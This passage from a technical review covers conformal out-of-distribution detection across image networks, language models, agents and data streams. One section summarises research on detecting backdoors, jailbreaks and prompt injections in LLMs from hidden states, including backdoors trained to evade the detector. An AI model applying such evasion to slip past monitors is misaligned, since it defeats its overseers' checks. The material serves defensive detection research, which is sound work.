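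Several early layers detected altered versions of familiar images, such as blurred or noisy photographs, better than the logits did. These alterations keep the original objects but change the edges and textures that early layers respond to. Whether such an image should count as an anomaly depends on the application. A user looking for new objects may not want alarms on slightly blurred pictures.

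*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) found a similar pattern with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding shallower layers improved detection of clearly different images up to a point, but left detection of similar images unchanged or made it worse. The final detector uses only the last two convolutional layers.

### Results on larger networks

The CIFAR and SVHN combinations in the standard benchmark are now too easy to show which good detectors are better, at least when the anomalies look very different from the training images. MaSF already caught more than 95% of OOD images in 14 of the 18 combinations. More recent work uses larger networks and photographs, where using many layers helps less consistently.

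*Catalyst* (2026) examined ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using a score based on the activation statistics of each stage. The scores of normal and OOD images overlapped heavily in the first three of the four stages, and only the last stage separated them well. The same pattern appeared for every OOD collection and architecture tested. This agrees with the explanation for similar images, since two natural photographs contain similar edges and textures even if one shows an unfamiliar species.

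Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Mysteries of the Deep*, studying seven kinds of image networks with ImageNet as the normal data. The final layer was usually the best single layer. They then averaged its confidence scores with those of earlier layers, testing every combination of a given size. The largest gains came from combining three to six well-chosen layers.

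The benefit of combining layers depended on how the network had been trained. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, gained the most, while vision transformers trained on class labels barely changed. For the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 and a network called Perception Encoder, combining many layers increased the number of missed anomalies.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues relate these differences to how the layers develop. In the smaller CLIP networks, layers that are far apart hold different information but often favour the same class, so combining them can add evidence that isn't conflicting. In networks trained on class labels, the early layers give almost equal probability to every class, and averaging in their confidence adds little.

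This result applies to confidence scores that the final classification step computes from earlier features. That step was trained only on the final layer's features, so it could miss useful information in an early layer. MaSF instead compares each layer's values with the normal values for that layer, so the weak results for early layers in large transformers do not show that MaSF would fail on those layers.

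With layers chosen automatically, the average miss rate of CLIP ViT-B/16 on four OOD collections fell from 42.27% to 30.70% at a 5% false alarm rate. The best earlier method in the comparison missed 33.12%. The miss rate fell from 57.34% to 25.51% on textures but rose from 37.41% to 45.58% on SUN, a collection of scenes.

Locating an anomaly within an image may call for somewhat earlier layers. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) looks for unknown objects in road scenes, pixel by pixel, using DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Of the 24 layers, the 16th and 21st gave the best results, ahead of the early layers and the last one. This is probably because they combine information about the type of object with enough detail to show where it is.

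The best depth also varies for satellite images. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) compared the first convolutional layer, the last one and eight chosen at random between them. Late layers often did well, but early and middle layers were competitive on some datasets.

### Choosing the layers

A user can test different layers on known anomalies, as long as the calibration images play no part in the choice. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* selects the best layer for each experiment in this way. Its largest dataset had no labelled shifts to test on, so it uses a middle layer there because such layers had often done well elsewhere. Layers that do well on one dataset may not do well on another. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that the best combinations were similar within one normal dataset but quite different between datasets.

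Their own selection rule needs only unlabelled normal images. For each combination of layers, it computes the entropy of a histogram of the average confidence scores. The entropy is low when most scores fall close together. The rule chooses the combination with the lowest entropy, on the idea that anomalies stand out more when normal scores are tightly grouped.

Low entropy does not guarantee good separation. A layer that gave every image the same score would have the lowest possible entropy and no power. The rule prevents this extreme case by always including the final layer, but adding a nearly constant layer can still narrow the spread of scores without improving their ranking. The selected combinations did well on average in the published tests, so the rule may be a useful guide, but it does not replace testing on plausible anomalies.

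The combination rule can also limit the damage from uninformative scores. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, convert each p-value to the matching point on a standard bell curve. Their statistic weights a clearly unusual score in proportion to its square and gives an ordinary one only a small linear effect. They assume independent scores in deriving it, but calibrating the final statistic on held-out images can still control false alarms. This rule did better than Fisher's, Simes' and Bonferroni's at combining different scores from networks trained to recognise altered copies of the same image. They did not test it on scores from different layers of a classifier.

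Reehorst and Schniter also point out that a classifier may discard information that would have revealed an anomaly. If a network trained on cats and dogs discards information about the background, its late layers may not register an unusual background. Early layers might still retain that information, but a different network could be a better source of it than more layers of the same network.

If both similar and very different anomalies are likely, the user can split the alarm level between a test on the last few layers and a test on all layers, each with ε = 0.025, and flag an image if either test raises an alarm. The combined false-alarm rate is at most 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other. For an anomaly that shifts the late-layer score by 2 standard deviations, the late-layer test detects about 52%, compared with 64% at the full 5% level. For one that shifts the all-layer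 score by 3.5, the all-layer test detects 94%, compared with 97%. This is a modest loss of power for a user who doesn't know which kind of anomaly to expect, and it avoids relying on an all-layer test that may detect almost no similar anomalies.

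## Does the method work on language models?

The conformal test applies unchanged to language models, because the rank argument holds for scores computed from any kind of input. Its power is less certain on language models than on images, and several published detectors use thresholds without a conformal guarantee. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state. Most detectors take their features from the last token's hidden state because it can reflect all the text before it.

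### Switching off neurons until the answer changes

Gupta and colleagues tested two medical models built on Llama 2. EYE-LLaMA answers questions about eye disease, and MentaLLaMA looks for signs of mental illness in social media posts. Both do badly outside their subjects. MentaLLaMA, for example, relates most of its answers on other topics to mental health.

The non-conformity measure is based on dropout tolerance, the fraction of a layer's neurons that must be switched off to change the model's answer:

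1. Let the model answer normally, and list the 30 neurons in the layer that were most active at the answer's last token.
2. Switch off five of them and generate the answer again.
3. Ask another language model, GPT-4o-mini, whether the two answers mean the same. If they do, switch off five more neurons and repeat, up to all 30.
4. When the meaning changes, subtract the fraction of neurons switched off from 1 to get the score.

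The idea is that a specialised model stores knowledge of its own subject with more redundancy, so an answer on an unfamiliar topic should change after fewer neurons are lost. Gupta and colleagues computed a p-value at an early, a middle and a late layer (7, 15 and 22) and merged the three by doubling their arithmetic mean. They calibrated on a random 20% of the in-domain questions, tested on the other 80%, and averaged the results over five such splits. The anomalies were questions about scientific articles on COVID-19 (COVID-QA) and multiple-choice questions from Indian medical exams (MedMCQA). They removed the eye questions from MedMCQA when testing EYE-LLaMA. The table gives AUROC.

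| Detector | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, raw score | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Layer 15, raw score | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Layer 22, raw score | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Layer 7, p-value | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Layer 15, p-value | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Layer 22, p-value | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
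| Majority vote of the layers | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Bonferroni | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The arithmetic mean beat the best single layer by 6 to 8 points on EYE-LLaMA and by 2 points on MentaLLaMA. But combining the layers with Bonferroni's rule did worse on EYE-LLaMA than using layer 7 alone, probably because the rule ranks inputs by their smallest p-value, so a normal question that looks odd at one of the weaker layers ranks as suspicious. An average is low only if most layers give low p-values.

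### Why the p-values beat the raw scores

At layer 7, the p-value has an AUROC 20 to 29 points higher than the raw score in all four columns. Calibration should not have improved any single layer, because a p-value depends only on the rank of the raw score and so should have practically the same AUROC.

The treatment of answers that never changed may explain part of the gap between the raw and p-value comparisons, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it. On normal eye questions, about 9% of answers stayed the same after all 30 neurons were removed at layer 7, 26% at layer 15 and 44% at layer 22. Suppose the raw comparison ranked these inputs as the most normal, while the p-value comparison left them out. If 9% of the COVID-19 answers also stayed the same at layer 7, the AUROC would fall only from 0.77 to about 0.72. For it to fall to 0.53, about 35% would have to stay the same, which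 would contradict the idea that answers to unfamiliar questions change more easily. The gap is also smallest at layer 22, where the largest share of normal answers stayed the same.

Ties could have a larger effect. Steps of five neurons up to 30 allow at most six different scores, so many normal and anomalous questions must have the same score. The AUROC should count each tied pair of a normal and an anomalous question as half correct. If the p-value comparison counted these pairs as fully correct, the AUROC would rise by half their share of all pairs, so a 24-point rise would require 48% of pairs to be tied. That could happen if about two-thirds of the answers in both groups changed at the first step. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the gap, so this is only a guess.

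The abstract reports improvements of up to 37%, which matches the difference between the combination (0.91) and layer 7's raw score (0.54) on MedMCQA. Comparing the combination with layer 7's p-value is fairer and gives a gain of 8 points. Even that gain is uncertain until someone explains the gap between layer 7's raw score and its p-value, because the combination uses the same p-values.

### Ties, skipped layers and false alarms

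AUROC also doesn't reflect the power lost to the multiplier. Doubling every mean leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, so the AUROC would be the same with a multiplier of 2 or 200. But the multiplier matters a great deal at a fixed alarm level. With a multiplier of 2 and ε = 0.05, the average of the three p-values has to be at most 0.025 to raise an alarm.

Coarse scores may prevent the average p-value from falling low enough to raise an alarm. In a sample of normal eye questions, switching off at most ten neurons at layer 15 changed 59% of the answers. Suppose only 10% of normal answers changed at the first step. The p-value at layer 15 would then be at least 0.10, and the doubled mean would be at least about 0.067, even with p-values near zero at the other two layers. A detector using all three layers would never raise an alarm at ε = 0.05, although its AUROC could still be high. Smaller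 steps or randomised p-values would reduce this problem.

The false-alarm bound holds when there are ties, but it may fail depending on how unchanged answers are handled. The paper's text describes their scores as undefined and averages the p-values of the remaining layers, while the printed algorithm gives them the lowest possible score. That score gives a p-value of 1 and a doubled mean of at least 0.67, so a single unchanged layer prevents an alarm at any usual ε. The bound still holds, but the test loses power. Skipping the layer avoids this loss, but the proof for the doubled mean assumes a fixed set of layers, so it no longer applies.

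For example, suppose three separate groups each contain 4.55% of normal questions, and each group's answers change at only one layer, which differs between groups. Suppose also that these questions have p-values of at most 0.05 at that layer, while all other normal questions have larger p-values at all three layers. Each layer's p-value is then valid among the questions with a defined score at that layer. But the detector flags all three groups at ε = 0.10, so its false-alarm rate is at least 13.6%. When no layer has a defined score, as happened for 3% of EYE-LLaMA's questions, calling the question normal cannot cause a false alarm, but it can hide an anomaly.

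The false alarm rate stayed within the bound for EYE-LLaMA at every ε from 0 to 0.5, but exceeded it for MentaLLaMA at some higher values of ε. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the calibration sample did not represent the training distribution well enough. This explanation is doubtful because the guarantee doesn't require calibration data to resemble the training data, and a random split makes the calibration and test questions exchangeable. Chance differences between splits also seem too small to explain the excess, since the results typically varied by about 0.001 between runs. Skipping layers is a more plausible cause, although nobody has tested this.

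### Is the score detecting the subject or the format?

The multiple-choice format may explain part of the detection. Among 500 eye questions whose answers changed easily at layer 15, 41% were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of 54 questions whose answers changed only after the loss of more than 30 neurons. All MedMCQA questions are multiple-choice, and for both models the combination detected them better than the COVID-19 questions, none of which are multiple-choice. Format cannot explain all of the detection, since MentaLLaMA still reached 0.95 on the COVID-19 questions. Calibrating multiple-choice and open questions separately would show how much detection remains when the format is the same.

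All the baselines use the same dropout procedure, so the study also does not show whether a simpler measure, the model's ordinary confidence in its answer, would have done as well. This matters because the method is slow. Using three layers can require 18 extra answers per question, each followed by a call to GPT-4o-mini.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) studied a related task, detecting wrong answers, in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They first built a strong detector from information in the model's output. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Hidden-state features can therefore perform well by themselves while adding little to the information already in the output. The result may differ for OOD detection, but the same comparison is needed there.

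Gupta and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their detector is the first for language models with theoretical guarantees. *SConU* (2025), published a few months earlier, had already used conformal p-values to test whether the model's uncertainty about a question was unusual compared with a calibration set, but it does not test the effect of switching off neurons.

### Agents that act in several steps

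A language-model agent works through a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) study the hidden states of such agents. They use an inductive conformal test to label each step as a success or a failure, then use those labels to train classifiers on the hidden states. The test itself does not score the hidden states.

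To score a step, the method runs the agent from that step several times and averages the final rewards. If the average is r, the non-conformity score is 1 − r when comparing the step with successful steps and r when comparing it with failing ones. This gives two p-values. The method labels a step a failure if its average reward is unusually low for a successful step but not unusually high for a failing one. It labels a step a success if the average is unusually high for a failing step but not unusually low for a successful one. Other steps get no label. With both alarm levels at 0.1, the method should on average label at most 10% of successful steps as failures and at most 10% of failing steps as successes.

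The experiments used Llama-2-7B agents in two text-based worlds, ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). They set aside about 20% of each world's training trajectories for calibration, roughly 280 in ScienceWorld and 570 in ALFWorld, and used another 20% to train a linear classifier, or probe, for each layer and time step. The probes were 83% to 100% accurate on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, 50% to 100% on new ones and 60% to 95% in ALFWorld.

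Kaur and colleagues report the probes' accuracy but no measured false-alarm rate for either the labels or the probes. The conformal bound covers only the labels, so a probe trained on valid labels can still make any number of mistakes. The bound is also relative to the steps that the calibration set treats as successful, and it doesn't extend to new kinds of tasks. The evaluation probably covered only labelled steps, in which case the accuracies also exclude ambiguous steps.

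To raise an alarm from the hidden states, a user could calibrate the probe's output on successful steps from trajectories that were not used to train the probe. Steps within a trajectory depend on one another, so the calibration set for a given time step should contain one step from each trajectory. The resulting test would be much faster than the reward test, which has to simulate many continuations.

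### Convergence across all layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, score hidden states directly. They mainly aim to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model. A backdoor appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a certain word or phrase. The model behaves normally on other prompts, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor.

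The detector reads the last token's hidden states before the model starts to answer. It takes the difference between each pair of successive layers, on the assumption that these differences are small and regular for normal prompts. It standardises every entry of a difference with the mean and standard deviation from 200 clean prompts, and uses the norm of the resulting vector as that layer's score. It then standardises the layer scores and combines them with a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlation between layers.

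The evaluation covered four models, each with 14 backdoors. The next table compares the full detector with a version that uses only the third-to-last layer. "Missed" is the share of triggered prompts that the detector did not flag.

| Model | Missed, one layer | Missed, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
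| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Using all layers clearly helped on Qwen2.5-7B, where some backdoors affected the middle of the network much more than the end. For one of them, the single-layer detector missed 70% of the prompts and the full detector missed none. On Qwen2.5-14B, the full detector's small advantage came with almost five percentage points more false alarms, so it may disappear at equal false-alarm rates. The Llama-3 average combines large differences in both directions. The full detector missed 5.5% of prompts for one backdoor, compared with 41.5% for the single layer, but it missed 30% for another, compared with 0.5%. As with images, many unaffected layers can mask a strong signal in a few.

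Using all layers also makes the detector harder to evade. Min and colleagues trained backdoors into Llama-3 with a penalty for high detector scores. At a moderate penalty, the all-layer detector missed between 0% and 15.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 35% to 98.5% for the single-layer detector. At the strongest penalty, the all-layer detector missed 76.5% of triggered prompts for one of the three backdoors.

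The same score also detected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or other text that the model processes. Jailbreaks mainly affected early layers, while backdoors mainly affected later ones. Prompt injections often affected the middle layers, but ordinary text instructions hidden in programming questions had their largest effect in late layers on three of the four models.

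The target false-alarm rate was 10%, but the measured averages were 12.4% to 15.6% in the backdoor tests, 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests and 13% to 19% in the prompt-injection tests. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation from using only 200 calibration prompts. By the Beta law, the false-alarm rate of a conformal threshold set on 200 prompts would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, but it would vary in both directions, and 53 of the 56 backdoor tests had rates above 10%. The tests may have shared calibration prompts, so their results may not be independent, but an excess on all four models suggests a systematic cause.

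The calibration procedure has a flaw that would produce this excess. The threshold is the 90th percentile of leave-one-out scores, but leaving out a prompt changes only the covariance matrix in the last step. The means and standard deviations still include that prompt, so the calibration scores are too low. With 4,096 independent, normally distributed entries per layer, the squared distance of a new clean prompt would be about 2% larger on average than that of a calibration prompt, or roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Real entries are correlated, which makes the shift smaller relative to the variation between prompts, but it still makes false alarms more likely. The threshold therefore has no conformal guarantee. Computing all the statistics on one set of clean prompts and the threshold on another would provide one.

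Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, also leave out this step. Their detector separates what a prompt asks for from how it presents the request, for example as a scene in a film script, and flags unusual presentations. It uses about 1,200 harmless prompts as a reference and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution. The false-alarm rate is then 5% only if the features closely follow a Gaussian distribution, including in the tail. The main comparison reports accuracy and F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one score, so readers can't tell from it whether the false-alarm rate was 5%.

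### What counts as a normal prompt?

The training classes usually define what is normal for an image classifier, but a general-purpose assistant has no such classes, and people constantly find new uses for it. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions did not transfer to emails or programming questions, so they calibrated on each of these separately. The method can therefore flag an unusual but harmless prompt because the calibration set contained nothing like it.

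Conversely, a harmful request may look ordinary. When Min and colleagues removed the jailbreak wording and left only the harmful request, their detector flagged 27% of these prompts on Llama-3 and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. The remaining 73% on Llama-3 are misses if "normal" means harmless, but not if it means similar to past prompts. Calibration cannot determine which definition to use, because it controls only how often the detector flags prompts like those in the calibration set.

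For a narrow service, normal requests can be defined as those it is meant to handle. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shop assistant that handles orders and returns and should reject a request for medical advice. They train a linear classifier on the hidden states of one layer, using requests inside and outside the service's scope. They choose the layer that best separates the two groups on development data, then calibrate the threshold on other requests inside the scope. The chance of rejecting a valid request is then at most ε + 1/(M + 1) on average, where M is the number of calibration requests.

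Detecting unusual features is a poor substitute for explicitly defining what a service should answer, because requests outside its scope can resemble valid ones. One test divided 77 kinds of banking request into 38 that were in scope and 39 that were not. The requests were similar, so a Mahalanobis distance on Llama-2-7B features reached an AUROC of only 0.67, compared with 0.96 for the trained classifier. To catch 95% of out-of-scope requests, the classifier had to reject 18% of valid ones, while the distance had to reject 83%. However, the classifier was trained on out-of-scope requests, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of layer contributed.

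Valid requests can change even when the scope stays the same. Customers may start writing longer messages, using another language or asking about a product launched after calibration, and the bound no longer covers these requests. This is why the tests of SCOPE include 500 paraphrased banking requests. The operator can add new kinds of valid request to the calibration set, but has to check them first, since automatically adding everything users send would also add attacks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) addresses changes of this kind, and *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) looks for new kinds of attack in a stream of attack prompts.

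The false-alarm rate also depends on how the operator draws the calibration prompts. One person's prompts tend to resemble each other, so if a random split puts some in the calibration set and others in the test set, the measured rate can look correct but understate the rate for new users. Splitting by user, with one randomly chosen prompt from each, gives a better estimate for a new user's first prompt. Updating the model changes its hidden states, so the operator then has to recompute the calibration scores, even if users' prompts have stayed the same.

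## What changes when many inputs or a stream are tested?

When anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. In a batch of 10,000 inputs with 100 anomalies, a detector with ε = 0.05 and a power of 80% catches 80 anomalies but also flags about 495 normal inputs, so 86% of its alarms are false. A bank that has to phone a customer about every flagged payment will probably care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the 5% false-alarm rate.

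### Limiting the share of false alarms

The false discovery rate averages the share of false alarms among all alarms over many batches, counting a batch without alarms as zero. Magesh and colleagues adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to several scores for one input, but Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published it in 1995 as a way to keep the false discovery rate at or below a chosen level q. For a batch of m inputs, it works as follows:

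1. Compute a p-value for each input and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

With ten inputs and q = 0.10, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.023, 0.028 and 0.038, and the rest are above 0.2. The fourth is below its threshold of 0.04, so the procedure flags all four inputs, even though the second p-value is above its threshold of 0.02.

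When m inputs are tested, flagging every input with a p-value of at most t produces at most about mt false alarms. If this flags k inputs, mt/k is a cautious estimate of the share that are false alarms. The procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below the target level q.

This can require a much stricter threshold. Suppose normal scores in the batch of 10,000 follow a standard bell curve, and anomalies score 2.49 standard deviations higher on average, which gives the 80% power above. With q = 0.10 and a very large calibration set, the procedure flags inputs with p-values up to about 0.00014, catching about 13 of the 100 anomalies and raising one or two false alarms. If 1,000 of the inputs were anomalies, the threshold would rise to about 0.005, and the same detector's power would rise from about 13% to 47%.

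### Why the shared calibration set matters

The standard proof of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumes independent p-values, but a shared calibration set makes the p-values of different inputs positively correlated. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of any two normal inputs is exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration inputs. Applying the same function, such as the logarithm, to both p-values does not change this correlation.

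The procedure still controls the false discovery rate because this dependence is positive. If a share π₀ of the batch is normal, the false discovery rate is at most π₀q on average over calibration sets and batches. It may be higher for an individual calibration set. A user who needs a guarantee for their own calibration set can apply the procedure to calibration-conditional p-values, but loses some power.

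When anomalies are common, π₀q is well below q and the procedure is stricter than necessary. John Storey's correction estimates π₀ from the large p-values, most of which belong to normal inputs. If 350 of 1,000 p-values exceed 0.5, the estimate is (1 + 350)/(1,000 × 0.5), or about 0.70, and the user can run the procedure at 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14, instead of 0.10. The correction makes almost no difference when only 1% of inputs are anomalies. It can fail for some positively dependent p-values, but Bates and colleagues prove that it is valid for conformal p-values.

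Fisher's method can test whether a batch contains any anomalies, but its usual threshold assumes independent p-values. P-values computed from the same n calibration inputs have a pairwise correlation of 1/(n + 2). This is tiny, but a batch of m new inputs has many pairs, and together they multiply the variance of Fisher's sum by about 1 + m/n. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, the variance quadruples and the standard deviation doubles. A threshold meant to be 1.645 standard deviations above the mean is then only 0.82 above it, so the false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of 5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%.

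The problem is small when the batch is much smaller than the calibration set. With a tenth as many new inputs as calibration inputs, the rate is about 5.8%. Bates and colleagues also give a correction for large batches, which divides the sum's deviation from its mean of 2m by √(1 + m/n) before comparing it with the usual threshold.

### How many calibration inputs a search needs

Finding a rare anomaly in a large batch requires a very small p-value, but a conformal p-value based on n calibration inputs cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). To flag just one of 1,000 inputs at q = 0.10, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less, so the calibration set must contain at least 9,999 inputs. With exactly 9,999, the anomaly must score higher than all of them.

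Anomalies are easier to detect when a batch contains several, because the threshold for the k-th smallest p-value is k times the threshold for the smallest. Flagging ten inputs together requires 999 calibration inputs, and flagging 100 requires 99. Calibration-conditional p-values need more calibration data. With the Simes correction at 90% confidence, the smallest possible p-value is about 4.6/n, so finding one anomaly among 1,000 inputs takes about 46,000 calibration inputs.

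Pournaderi (2026), in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests*, measured the effect of scarce normal data in a simulation. Each batch had 200 inputs, ten of them anomalies, and each input consisted of 20 numbers. The normal inputs followed a Gaussian distribution, and q was 0.10. The table gives the share of anomalies caught for different amounts of normal data.

| Method | 400 normal inputs | 1,000 normal inputs | 2,000 normal inputs |
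|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance, conformal | 7.3% | 40.5% | 52.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, conformal | 3.8% | 18.3% | 33.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, calibrated by simulation | 33.6% | 33.8% | 36.9% |
| AdaDetect with a random forest | 0.3% | 10.8% | 21.8% |

The first two methods used half of the normal data for calibration. With 200 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value was 1/201, so the procedure had to flag at least ten inputs or none. The third method fitted a Gaussian to all the normal data and simulated as many calibration scores as it needed. Its advantage nearly disappeared once there were 2,000 normal inputs. Simulation worked here because the data were Gaussian, which a user can't assume for network features.

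AdaDetect, which learns its score from the batch, did worse than both fixed distances. The batch had ten anomalies among 190 normal inputs, which gives a classifier very little to learn from.

### Using time, place or group

Anomalies often cluster. For example, attacks on a computer network may come mostly at night, so an unusual connection at 3 a.m. deserves more suspicion than the same connection at noon. A user could divide each p-value by a weight that is larger where anomalies are more common. With a weight of 4, a p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.005. However, the weighted values are no longer valid p-values, especially if the user estimates the weights from the same batch.

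Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, solve this with a second calibration. They pair each new input with a held-out normal input, its mirror, and give both the same weight. If the new input is normal, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the smaller weighted value. The number of pairs in which the mirror has the smaller value, and that value is at most t, therefore estimates the number of false alarms at threshold t. The estimated share of false alarms is

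(1 + pairs where the mirror is smaller and at most t) / (pairs where the new input is smaller and at most t).

The method finds the largest t for which this ratio is at most q, then flags the new inputs counted in the denominator at that t. The weights can depend on the batch as long as swapping an input with its mirror would not change them. Under the same restriction, the user can also use the data to choose between several classifiers.

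This flexibility requires a mirror set as large as the batch, in addition to the training and calibration sets. The added 1 also means that at q = 0.10 the method flags either no inputs or at least ten, so it is suited to finding clusters of anomalies and can't flag just one.

### Bounding the false alarms in one batch

A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over batches, so the share of alarms that are false can differ from batch to batch. A detector that raised no false alarms in nine batches and only false alarms in the tenth would have a rate of 10%. The guarantee also requires the user to choose q before seeing the results. Someone who sees too few alarms at 5% and tries 10%, then 15%, can't rely on the 15% figure.

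*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on the actual share of false alarms among flagged inputs. The bound holds for all thresholds at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It uses the fact that the joint distribution of the p-values of normal inputs depends only on the sizes of the calibration set and the batch, if no scores are tied. A computer can therefore simulate this distribution without the data or the network.

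The simulations give a curve that bounds the number of normal p-values at or below each threshold. If the bound is 12 at some threshold and the detector flags 60 inputs there, at most 20% of those alarms are false. The bound still holds if the user moves the threshold after seeing the results. It can be tightened by using the large p-values to limit how many inputs in the batch can be normal. It can also be tightened by using the fact that, when the threshold rises, the number of false alarms cannot increase by more than the total number of alarms.

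In a simulation with 1,000 calibration inputs and test batches of 1,000 inputs, 10% of which were anomalies, the 90% bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs. Song and colleagues note that the bound can be loose at any single threshold because it has to cover all of them. The bound also assumes that the normal inputs still match the calibration data.

### Betting against a normal stream

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a whole batch, but a car has to react to each camera image as it arrives. At 20 images per second, testing every image separately at ε = 0.01 would cause a false alarm about every five seconds. A real change in the surroundings usually affects many images in a row, so a detector can wait for evidence to accumulate.

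A conformal test martingale accumulates this evidence like the capital of a gambler who bets that p-values will be small. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by a × p^(a−1) after each p-value p, where a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. The average multiplier is 1 when p-values are uniform, so the bet is fair as long as the inputs are normal.

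If the p-values are also independent, a 1939 theorem by Jean Ville limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 to at most 1%, however long the stream. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. Three p-values of 0.01 at the start of the stream would raise the capital to 125 and set off the alarm.

With this guarantee, a sudden change after a long run of normal inputs can take many inputs to trigger an alarm. With a = 0.5, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per normal input, so after 100 inputs it is around four billionths of its starting value. Practical detectors therefore limit their memory or reset the capital, and then need different alarm thresholds.

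Reusing one calibration set also breaks the independence, so an unlucky set can eventually make the capital grow without any anomaly.

Martingales can also help when many streams run at once, for example one per user of a service. The capital at a fixed time is an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the stream is normal. Pournaderi explains that a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can be applied to e-values with any dependence between them. For m streams and a target false discovery rate q, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th largest capital is at least m/(qk), then flags the k streams with the largest capital. Flagging a single user among 1,000 at q = 0.10 would require a capital of at least 10,000.

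### Detecting unfamiliar conditions from a moving car

In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos applied martingales to simulated driving. In their main experiment, a network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller used the estimate to brake. The network had trained on images with little or no rain. In one episode with heavier rain, the network's error reached almost 11 metres and the approaching car crashed.

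They built two detectors, both of which average the capital over all values of a between 0 and 1, so that nobody has to choose one. One detector uses a variational autoencoder, which can produce several slightly different reconstructions of an image. Each reconstruction gives a p-value, and the detector computes a capital M from the p-values of a single image. It then updates a running sum,

S ← max(0, S + log M − δ),

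and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The constant δ keeps S near zero while the images are normal. The other detector uses the distance to a learned centre (deep SVDD), which gives one p-value per image, and computes the capital from only the last 5, 10 or 20 images.

Both detectors were tested on 200 simulated episodes and caught all 92 with heavy rain. Depending on the settings, they raised zero to two false alarms in the 108 normal episodes. The average delay was 12 to 21 images, or about a second at most. These are good results, but a typical episode lasted only about seven seconds, so the normal ones add up to about 13 minutes of driving. A detector with no false alarms in that time could still average several per hour.

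The thresholds came from a search for settings with a short delay, not from Ville's theorem, whose assumptions fail for both detectors. The first detector's reconstructions all come from the same image, so one odd but normal image can produce many small p-values. This happened when the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The second detector uses consecutive images, which resemble each other, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values may not be independent.

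The second detector was also much faster, at about 2 milliseconds per image. With 20 reconstructions, the first took 75 milliseconds, which is too slow for images that arrive every 50 milliseconds.

Another experiment tested attacks in which black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving controller. The detectors caught all 105 attacks, 69 of which caused a crash. The detectors had only 127 calibration images, and the results for this test do not include a false-alarm rate.

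### Anomalies that no single image shows

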